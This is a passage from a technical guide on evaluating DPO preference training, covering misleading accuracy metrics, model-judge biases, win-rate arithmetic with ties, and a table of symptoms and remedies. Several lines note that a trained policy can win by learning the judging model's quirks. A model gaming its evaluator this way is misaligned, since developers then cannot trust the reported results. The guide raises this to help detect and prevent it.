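One reason is that q measures a change from the reference model, while the policy generates responses from its total probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives y₁ a log-probability of −120 and y₂ one of −115, and training raises h to 4. The predicted preference for y₁ is then 0.60, and TRL's `rewards/accuracies` counts the pair as correct. The policy is still about 2.7 times as likely to generate y₂ as y₁, because training closed only 4 of the original log-probability gap of 5. In principle, this accuracy could be 100% even if the policy were more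 likely to generate the losing response in every pair.

Accuracy also covers only answers that someone has already written. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected answer less likely rather than the chosen one more likely. No preference metric measures whether the text that gains probability instead is better or worse. Furuta and colleagues argue that a falling probability for the preferred answer doesn't always matter in open-ended writing, where it can help the policy find better answers, but is more of a concern in mathematics and code. TRL records the log-probabilities of both answers, so a developer can watch for a steep fall and then read samples from the policy to see what it writes instead.

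### Judging the answers

The last check is to have judges compare the answers directly. Intended users are the best judges. If the budget allows only a model as the judge, neither it nor any model from the same family should have labeled the training pairs or helped choose the saved version. Otherwise, a policy can win by learning the judge's quirks.

Current model judges still need to be checked against people, because Li and colleagues found position bias in 2025 and Subasic and colleagues found weak agreement with human rankings in 2026. Neither study measured how much these errors distort a comparison between two preference losses. Having both people and the model judge about a hundred pairs would give a rough idea of the distortion for a particular task.

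The judge should see each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changes with the order, the result should count as a tie. Furuta and colleagues instead averaged the two probabilities and counted 0.5 or more as a win. Under that rule, a tiny difference can decide the result, and an exact tie goes to the trained model.

Suppose the new model wins 84 of 200 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 56. Counting each tie as half a win gives 57%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Dropping the ties gives 60%, which seems more decisive but leaves out the 30% of comparisons that showed no difference. The developer should report all three counts, along with the average length of each model's answers. The standard error reflects only the variation due to the choice of prompts. Repeating the training with another random seed shows how much the result varies between training runs.

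Disagreement also limits win rates. If people split 60 to 40 in favor of short answers over long ones, a policy that always writes short answers can win only 60% of votes against one that always writes long answers. On such prompts, the developer should also sample several answers from each policy to see whether the kind the minority prefers ever appears.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
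|---|---|---|
| Margins on ties keep growing | The dataset omits ties or records a winner for them, or the policy has learned a habit such as favouring length | Add ties with a label of 0.5 to the fitting loss, or model them as an outcome. Check the sign of the margin against length |
| The loss barely falls | Most labels are near 0.5, smoothing was applied twice, or the learning rate is too low | Subtract the minimum loss, turn off global smoothing, raise the learning rate, and collect clearer pairs if the minimum is already close |
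| Margins stay near zero although the labels are clear | The labels refer to the wrong answer in some records, or the trainer dropped them | Run the tests on the loss function and inspect one batch by hand |
| Predictions are much more extreme than held-out votes | Majority verdicts, raw judge probabilities, or too many passes over the data | Use vote shares, calibrate the judge on individual votes, smooth unanimous labels, stop earlier |
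| The loss becomes negative | The run uses robust DPO | Switch to the fitting loss unless flips are random and their rate is known |
| The policy writes in one style | A small β turns a modest majority into near-certainty, or the judge rewards that style | Raise β, reward variety separately, train for different groups, or let the model ask what the user wants |
| Both answers become much less probable and samples deteriorate | The loss constrains only the gap between them | Penalise changes in their sum, stop earlier, or use pairs closer to what the policy writes |
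| Predictions are good but answers are poor | β is too large, or the pairs don't resemble the policy's own answers | Search lower values of β and compare at equal KL, then collect labels on new answers from the policy |
| The model wins only with the judge that made the labels | The policy has learned that judge's biases | Relabel a sample with people and use an unrelated judge |
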